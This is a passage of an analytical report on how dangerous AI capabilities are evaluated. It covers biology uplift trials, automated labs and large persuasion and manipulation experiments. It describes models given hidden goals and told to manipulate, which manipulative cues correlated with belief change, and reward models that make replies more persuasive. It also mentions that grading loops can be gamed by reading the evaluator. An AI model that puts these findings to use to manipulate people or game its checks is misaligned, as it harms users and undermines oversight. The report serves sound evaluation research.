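Here D_o is the disagreement between the graders and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On finished sets of questions, AISI typically saw values between 0.75 and 0.90, so its automatic and human graders disagreed only 10 to 25 per cent as much as expected by chance.

That agreement may not carry over to a new model, because a grader that marks a weak model's answers accurately can make mistakes on a stronger model's. When AISI tests a system that is much more capable or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each set of questions. This check is fairly rough, because if the grader agreed with the experts on 45 of the 50, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 79 to 96 per cent.

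An older study of whole research protocols, *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), found lower accuracy. Three experts reviewed a language model's verdicts on 18 protocols and judged 80.4 per cent of them accurate. The figure was 91.1 per cent for completeness and 71.3 per cent for the weakest of the five criteria. The experts could read the model's verdicts and reasons before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

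Even perfect agreement would only show that the model grades as an expert reader does. Both could approve a protocol that fails in the laboratory. They could also both reject one that works. In its example instructions, AISI tells the grader to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive, so a sound method that the rubric's writer never thought of would score badly.

### In silico tasks

Modern biology includes a lot of computer work, and testers can have a model do that work rather than describe it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing code for liquid-handling robots, which move measured amounts of liquid between containers, and on designing DNA fragments for later assembly. Every agent scored above the median human expert. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, 2026) tested whether seven agents could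 choose and operate specialist biological software. The agents managed the initial steps, and the researchers recommend further tests of whether agents can use the software to produce useful designs.

The biology tests most like a capture-the-flag task are those that a program can check, either by running code for a laboratory robot in a simulator or by comparing a design with its specification. The tester can reset everything and try again. A pass shows that the model can do the computer part of a job, but not that the design would work in a living cell, because the simulator contains only the biology that its programmers put into it.

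### Expert review

If a plan has no answer key and no simulator can run it, testers can ask a specialist whether it would work. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls expert grading the gold standard for open-ended work, but also expensive and slow.

Expert grading takes even longer when it is done carefully. In *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of turning written protocols into instructions for laboratory machines, eight biologists with three to five years' experience graded a sample of responses to validate the scores. Two of them scored each response separately, without knowing which model had written it or what score the automatic grader had given, so that score could not influence theirs. But if two experts each spent 15 minutes on every one of 500 answers, the grading would take 250 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work for one person.

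Experts also make mistakes. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend having several experts grade the same answer, because disagreement may reveal a careless grader or an unclear rubric.

Cheaper automatic graders can do some of this work. In the RAND report by Dev and colleagues, a grader with a rubric had an error rate 9 to 25 percentage points lower than baseline automatic graders. It also matched a small group of human graders at a far lower cost, but the human graders weren't experts, so the result does not show that the grader could replace a virologist.

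### Novices working on a computer

None of these tests involves the person the threat model describes, who is often a novice using a chatbot. An uplift study includes such people and compares how well they do a task with and without an AI model.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published such a study in February 2026. They kept the work wholly digital, which Scale AI says was to limit potential harm. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds such as English, film and sociology answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds, who could program in Python, did the longer coding tasks, each working either with models throughout or with only the internet. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants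 had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Access to models helped on seven of the eight benchmarks. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being right with and without models, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was roughly 3.4 times higher with models, at just over 17 per cent compared with about 5 per cent. The table gives mean scores out of 1 for some of the tasks.

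| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 |
| DNA fragment task from ABC-Bench | 0.167 | 0.778 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – |

Long-Form Virology was the exception. Both groups received the main research paper on the subject, so the models had less to add. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

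The comparison with experts is less impressive because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the same tests. The study was small, with ten people supplying all the novice answers on six of the benchmarks. Participants also knew which condition they were in. Still, the study is good evidence of uplift on this kind of task, because the rise from 5 to 17 per cent is large and the interval is well above 1.

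It also shows how badly novices check a model's answers. On most of the benchmarks that allowed a comparison, the best model working alone did better than novices with access to models. Although 83.1 per cent of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were completely confident in an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may hold back a malicious user more than a refusal, because the user can recognise a refusal immediately and look elsewhere. This assumes that the user is bad at checking answers.

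### The laboratory trial

In July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing how much GPT-4o helps with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). Such hands-on studies were rare, and most had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial with 153 participants, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

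The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

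The five tasks together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers chose safe materials and kept the tasks separate so that no participant would make anything dangerous. They stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

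The researchers registered their plan in advance, with one main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). To keep the grading fair, staff mixed the two groups' samples and tested them without knowing who had produced them. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with models completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group.

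The table shows the results for each task. The percentages for most single tasks are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
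| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value that means no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without. That difference is statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.025), but this was one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several at once. A standard correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125.

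Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the trial. The statistical model estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 85.5 per cent probability that the true effect is positive. For completing all three core tasks, it estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

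### Why the trial settles so little

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to compare the groups reliably. If two more people with models had completed the core tasks, their group would have had the higher success rate. The interval for the main outcome is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

The trial therefore leaves open whether models helped novices complete the core tasks. The post-hoc estimate is more precise because it also uses the tasks where many people succeeded, but it still allows anything from a modest handicap to a large benefit. Hong and colleagues conclude from it that an average effect above about 2.6 times is unlikely, though this limit applies to this sort of participant using models from mid-2025.

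The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

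One can work out how large a trial would have to be. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed without a model and 10 per cent succeed with one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value of z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm that the tester will accept, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. The calculation is then

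n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

So the trial would need about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total, which is more than five times as many as took part. At 156 hours each, they would spend about 135,000 hours in the laboratory, and the organisers would have to recruit extra people to cover dropouts. If the organisers tested only for a benefit, as Hong and colleagues did with a one-sided test, they would need about 340 people per group.

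The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. When successes are rare, the gap is small, and a laboratory trial needs so many people that it is expensive even with better instruments.

A larger trial would also take time to organise, and models keep changing. During this eight-week trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, so participants could use the new models for only part of it.

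Giving partial credit yields more information from the same number of participants. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and found that the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. This is reasonable evidence that the models helped somewhat, although people who got further but then failed still produced nothing.

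### Why the computer and laboratory results may differ

The two novice studies came out in the same month and used models of roughly the same generation. One found that accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, while the other found a factor of perhaps 1.4, which could easily reflect no effect at all. Part of this difference comes from how well novices did without a model. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. On a test where novices score 5 per cent by themselves, the ratio can rise much further.

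The obvious explanation for the rest is that laboratory work depends on physical skill and tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. Participants' opinions support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and participants with access to models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

The results for single tasks fit this explanation less well. Cell culture, which specialists expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, showed the clearest gain from using models. Molecular cloning showed none, although much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, which is more mental than manual work. Models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials for this task. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet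 group, but submitted a correct one no sooner. In the computer study, however, the largest gain came on a task that involved DNA fragments. The cloning result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a gain of up to about 70 per cent, but it suggests that a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle.

Another explanation is that novices could not tell good advice from bad, as in the computer study. Benchmark questions are also written by experts, who state the problem in the correct technical terms, while novices have to describe it without that help. In the laboratory, a wrong answer can waste days because the participant may not learn of the mistake until the experiment has failed.

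Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Using the models more may not have been enough to help, since Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of use and success at cell culture. They could not tell whether participants lacked skill in using the models or the models had little useful help to offer. Novices with more practice, or with software built for the purpose, might gain more than these participants did.

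The laboratory trial comes closer to the real danger, but it is still a substitute. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning. Completing all five tasks would therefore show useful skills, but not the ability to carry out the whole process alone.

### Automated laboratories

If laboratory labor is the main expense of the decisive check, robots might make it cheaper. Published work on harmless tasks shows that models can already contribute to laboratory experiments, but people still do much of the work.

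In December 2025, OpenAI described an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method for molecular cloning, received the results, and suggested more changes. Over several rounds, its changes made the method 79 times as efficient. OpenAI chose this kind of test because most advances in biology depend on experiments, whereas people can check mathematical ideas without them.

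The task offered continuous reward because efficiency is a number, but the checking was not automatic. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that human scientists carried out each protocol and reported the results to the model. The experiment shows what a model can do when scientists provide reliable laboratory feedback.

Robots could take over some of that work if models can write instructions for them. Liu and colleagues tried scripts written by AI agents on real equipment, and all three of their laboratory checks succeeded. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, also reports that his team has validated AI-written protocols in real laboratories. Liu and colleagues' three successes show that the simulated task had some connection to reality, but they can't establish how often such scripts work. Even if only 40 per cent of scripts worked,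 all three would succeed about one time in 16.

Many laboratory steps still need a person. *LabCompiler* divides 100 laboratory protocols into 643 units of work and labels 376 as suitable for automation and 267 as human work. If every unit took the same amount of labour and robots did all the automated ones at no cost, people would still do 42 per cent of the work, so the labour cost would fall by a factor of about 2.4 at most. In practice the units differ, and a laboratory that runs one protocol on hundreds of samples would save more labour than one that runs hundreds of different protocols, though neither could use robots to make cells grow faster.

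In the novice trial, machines already did most of the measuring. An instrument counted the living cells, and DNA sequencing results came back within 24 hours. Participants spent the eight weeks learning to produce samples worth measuring. A robot could not replace them, because the trial tested whether novices could do the work. Automation can reduce the resources needed to find out whether a protocol works, but it does little to help find out whether a beginner can follow it.

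That distinction would matter less if the person in the threat model had access to an automated laboratory. A novice who could send a model's plan to a commercial laboratory, and get it past any screening of orders, would not need hands-on laboratory skill. Having a robot follow the plan would then test fairly directly what that person could achieve, and the low completion rates in the novice trial would be much less reassuring.

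## Persuasion tests and the need for human participants

A model has persuaded someone only if the conversation changed that person's opinion or behaviour. A program can't confirm this the way it confirms a flag, and testing one person isn't enough, because people also change their answers for other reasons. Persuasion tests therefore need groups of people. They are still much easier to run than the laboratory trial, since each participant spends about 15 minutes at a computer instead of eight weeks at a bench, and researchers can recruit thousands of participants online.

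### How a trial reaches a verdict

Suppose a participant rates her agreement with a policy at 40 out of 100, talks to a model that argues for the policy, and then rates her agreement at 50. The model may have caused the rise, but she may also have thought harder about the question the second time, or guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. To separate these causes, researchers randomly assign participants to a persuasive conversation or to a control group without one. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their final ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the conversation is the likely cause.

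Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then talked to a language model for an average of nine minutes, and participants rated the statements again. The calculation is simple:

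effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

If the averages are 58 and 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. The researchers also adjusted for each participant's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

The interpretation of a measured persuasion effect depends on what the control group does. Half of the topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026), a randomized study of chatbots' influence, concerned how people interact with chatbots, so just using one could change a participant's views. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of voice conversations, found that models shifted opinions even when they were not told to persuade. A chat about the same topic is therefore not a neutral comparison, and some researchers have the control group talk to a model about something unrelated.

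Dropouts can undo the benefit of random assignment. If people who dislike the model's arguments leave early, the model will look more persuasive than it is. Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants left Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments after assignment. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that these people had kept their original opinions, and the main results held.

The result of a persuasion test describes the group as a whole, and the average can hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinion after every message from the model. About half barely changed their opinions, while the others shifted substantially early on and then partly drifted back.

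### How many people a trial needs

The reasoning behind the sample size for the laboratory trial also works for ratings. With the same 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

where σ² is the variance of the ratings within a group and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. The table assumes a standard deviation (σ) of 20 points.

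| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 |
| 5 points | 250 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 6,300 |

Showing that a model persuades people at all is therefore cheap, because the effect of a conversation is often around 10 points. Finding out which of two good prompts is better is much more expensive, since their effects may differ by only a point or two. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour. At that rate, if each session took 20 minutes, a comparison precise enough to detect a 1-point difference would cost about £50,000 in participants' pay alone.

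Adjusting for participants' first ratings can reduce the number of people needed. If first and final ratings have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r². In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, r was 0.94, which would cut the number of people needed by 88 per cent. The reduction is smaller in a treatment group because a persuasive conversation changes some people's ratings more than others'.

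An assumed standard deviation of 20 points seems realistic even after this adjustment. One comparison in the 2026 trial, between 1,396 conversations with one kind of persuader and 1,081 with another, had a 95 per cent interval of about ±1.65 points around the estimate. A simple comparison of two groups would produce that interval if the standard deviation were about 21 points.

### Comparing prompts and models

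Hackenburg and colleagues used their large sample to learn what makes a model persuasive. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and gave each model one of eight prompts. The most successful prompt, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible.

Some of the other prompts, including deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than the basic one. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Moral reframing ties the argument to that person's values. Research on human persuaders supports both techniques, so a tester who relied on it to choose a prompt, without running a trial, could easily have chosen a less persuasive one.

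Later training also affected how persuasive the models were. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. The researchers then used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the combinations of model, prompt and training predicted to be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the conditions tested.

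More persuasive configurations also tended to be less accurate. With the prompt about facts and evidence, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling another model to make up information did not significantly change how persuasive it was.

### Debaters and canvassers

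The 2026 trial compared models with skilled people. In its four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations without knowing whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political subject.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders considerable help. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the model would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

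| Human persuaders | Effect against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The smallest lead is 4.1 points (95 per cent interval 2.5 to 5.7), which is strong evidence that the models were more persuasive in this setting. But the setting favoured the models on length and speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

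The trial therefore gives good evidence about text chat with strangers, but much less about conversations in person or with a trusted friend. The participants were also volunteers with a financial reason to stay. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and perhaps few people would give a political chatbot that much attention without being paid.

### Opinions, lasting opinions and actions

An opinion rating given straight after the conversation is a proxy for most of the dangers people worry about. Someone trying to influence an election, for example, needs the change in opinion to last until polling day and affect the vote. Researchers therefore also measure whether the new opinion lasts and whether the person will make a sacrifice because of it.

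In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The later trial had a longer follow-up and a test with real money, for which Hackenburg and colleagues recruited canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The table shows effects relative to the control group. For donations, one point equals a penny per person.

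| Outcome | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Opinion 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Donation straight after the conversation | 21.3 points | 6.6 points |
| New donation about 4.5 months later | Not detectable | Not detectable |

The models beat the canvassers on both immediate measures and raised more than three times as much extra money. But only about a seventh of their effect on opinions lasted, so a tester would draw very different conclusions from the first row and the second. The small lasting effect still suggests that some people changed their minds, because those who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to repeat it months later.

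Measuring a lasting change also takes far more people. Under the assumptions used earlier, a trial needs 38 people per group to detect a change of 12.9 points and about 1,700 per group to detect a change of 1.9 points. Some participants will not return, and in the opinion experiments only about two thirds returned.

A computer can easily record exactly how many pence each person donated. The trial still needs a control group, because some people would have donated anyway. Donations also can't represent every action that requires a sacrifice. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing one's vote, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on opinions were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour.

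An effect in a survey also doesn't translate directly into one in a campaign. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate the difference. It described a video that had moved opinions by 16 points in a survey, and asked how much of that effect would remain a day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. This is a sensible way to get a rough figure, but it substitutes expert judgement for the decisive measurement.

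### Manipulative tactics and their success

Testers could avoid measuring opinions if they could judge a model by its tactics. Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

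In one group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive. The control group read cards with arguments slanted towards one side, so the study measured how much more persuasive the model was than slanted text. Its results aren't directly comparable with effects measured against an unrelated chat.

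A language model then searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the tested model's replies when that model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. Participants in both groups changed more than the control group on three of the four outcomes, with no significant difference between the two groups. If the cues were a good proxy for success, participants whose model had the instructions should have changed more. The instructions did affect some outcomes in investment and health, but the researchers did not count cues there.

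Results also varied by cue. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting, which would make such appeals look ineffective even if they helped.

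The measure of success was also fairly coarse. For participants who started on the opposite side from the model, the researchers recorded whether they crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted as a success but a move from 10 to 49 did not. Such a coarse measure makes it harder to detect a difference between groups. Even so, a large increase in cues with no clear increase in success is good evidence that counting cues can't replace a trial. The count is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model behaves manipulatively.

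### Countries and topics

A persuasive argument may work differently in London and Delhi, whereas a cyber exploit works the same way in both. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference in outcomes. Indian participants strengthened their existing beliefs less often on policy and health but were more willing to commit money or take a further step, so calling them more or less persuadable overall would be misleading. The tests compared how often each outcome occurred in each country without subtracting the rate in that country's control group, so part of the difference may reflect how willing people were to sign or donate in general.

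Results also varied by topic. The model did best on investment and worst on health, where it was sometimes less effective than the cards. The health cards imitated reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, which made the model look weaker by comparison. In the 2026 trial, AI outperformed human persuaders on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Testing a single policy would therefore have shown that the models were ahead, but not by how much overall.

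Covering several countries and topics quickly reduces the number of participants in each group. Splitting ten thousand participants across nine experiments with three groups each leaves about 370 per group. If the outcome were a rating with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be enough to detect a difference of about 4 points between groups.

### Limits on testing harmful influence

Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they invented the investment funds, supplements and campaign groups in their study. Participants believed they were risking part of a real bonus. The researchers told them the truth afterwards, in a debriefing that ended with a compulsory quiz.

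These precautions limit what the trial can measure. Correcting a false belief straight afterwards is right, but it means the tester can't learn how long the belief would have lasted. The people most at risk from manipulation may also be the people testers should be most reluctant to recruit, and someone who has agreed to take part in a study may be more guarded than the target of a fraud. The donation experiment doesn't show whether a model that persuades people to give pennies to a charity would be equally good at persuading them to send money to a swindler, or whether they might become suspicious.

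### Language models as judges

If a language model could predict whether an argument would change someone's mind, most of these costs would disappear. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters mark the replies that succeed, which provides a record of real changes of mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one marked reply and one unmarked reply. Eight language models judged every reply separately.

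The models were wrong in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters in 58.9 per cent of cases, and chance would give 50 per cent, so its kappa was (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.178.

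The record is imperfect because a poster may have changed their mind without marking the reply, so even an ideal judge would appear to make some mistakes. But the models' errors followed a pattern, as they favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more open to replies that brought in something new. The models also agreed with one another more than with people, so a panel of several models would probably repeat the same errors.

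*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a much better result. Its judge agreed with the majority of human raters 72 per cent of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive, while pairs of human raters agreed with each other only 56 per cent of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because a majority's ratings are less erratic than one person's. More importantly, the raters reported which argument seemed more persuasive, but not whether it had changed their own minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overstate real persuasion. A model that predicts the ratings fairly well can therefore still be poor at predicting whether an argument will change people's minds.

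### Simulated listeners

Another substitute is to have a language model play the participant. A persuasion test is then as quick to run and reset as a cyber task, but the substitute works only if the model responds as a person would.

Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models do this badly. They built a deliberately poor persuader that only repeated a sentence saying that the claim was true or that it was false. On average, this repetition moved the simulated listener 7.6 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. The repeating persuader ranked second when compared with five current models, and first when the researchers gave the listener some background on how its beliefs were connected. Anyone who used these listeners to search for the most persuasive system could end up choosing one that repeats a single sentence.

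The researchers then built a better listener around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability attached to each. A language model breaks the persuader's message into separate claims, a fixed rule updates the probabilities, and a language model writes the reply. Against this listener, the repeating persuader came last. A language model also judged the listener's behaviour about as human as that of real participants, though this check was automatic too. When the researchers compared the listeners with what people had done, the average error was 0.143 for the new listener and 0.145 for the ordinary one. They used 76 participants and one claim for this test, and treat the result as a pilot.

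Language models that give realistic answers can still misjudge how much a message changes people's answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older language models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with messages about climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard statistical methods did, but they misjudged the effects of the messages by about 9 points on average, twice the error of the statistical methods. The models' error is nearly as large as the whole effect of a typical AI conversation in the 2025 experiments.

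Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate. The errors were largest for actions, partly because the simulated participants acted on their beliefs more than real people do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the real participants and ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulations. Newer models might do better, but a tester would need human trials to find out.

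### Claim counts and the reward model

The most promising substitutes use data from people who took part in earlier trials. The simplest is to count the factual claims a persuader makes. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. In the 2026 trial, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

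Counting the facts in a model's replies costs almost nothing, but the count is reliable only if nobody tries to maximise it, because a model could score very well by filling its replies with irrelevant facts. The count may also be a poor guide to behaviour, since earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

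A reward model is a more flexible proxy. It is trained to predict a score, in this case how much a reply will change someone's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations with real participants. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted score. The researchers then tested this method on new participants to see whether the predictions held.

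On open models the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, the reward model added 2.32 points. It raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On models already tuned by their developers, it added only 0.63 points on average, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 points in the next. The researchers suggest that these models write similar replies each time, which gives the reward model less to choose from. The reward model compared only replies to the same prompt, so searching across different prompts might produce a larger gain.

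These results are better evidence that a substitute for human participants can work than agreement with human ratings would be, because the chosen replies persuaded new people. The reward model took 56,283 conversations to build but takes very little effort to use. Unlike an answer key, it only predicts the result, and its predictions may fail on a new model or a new kind of argument. Checking them still requires a trial. On the assumptions used earlier, that trial would need almost 16,000 people per group to detect a gain of 0.63 points.

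Others could build the same tool, including a campaign or company that records how people respond to its messages. That is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations from their trial. Others could use transcripts labelled with how much each person's views changed to train a more persuasive model.

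## How the price and accuracy of checking limit a search

To find out the most a model can do, a tester has to search for the best configuration. The tester tries one, grades the result, keeps the configuration if it beats the best so far, and repeats. If the grader is a program, software can run the whole loop. For example, in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes candidate programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system builds new candidates from the best ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this method only works on problems that have an evaluator.

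Such a loop can be cheap. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system that improves programs for problems in fields such as mathematics and signal processing. An average run of 50 rounds costs $41.37, or about 83 cents a round. These problems are harmless, but the loop is the same. By default the system can't read the evaluator's code, which makes it harder to get a high score without solving the problem.

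If an attempt costs *a* and a verdict costs *v*, a budget *B* pays for

k = B / (a + v)

attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and the tester has $1,000. A program that grades for a tenth of a cent allows 999 attempts, while an expert who charges $24 per verdict allows 40. If computing became half as expensive, the first number would almost double and the second would stay at 40.

### One success in many attempts

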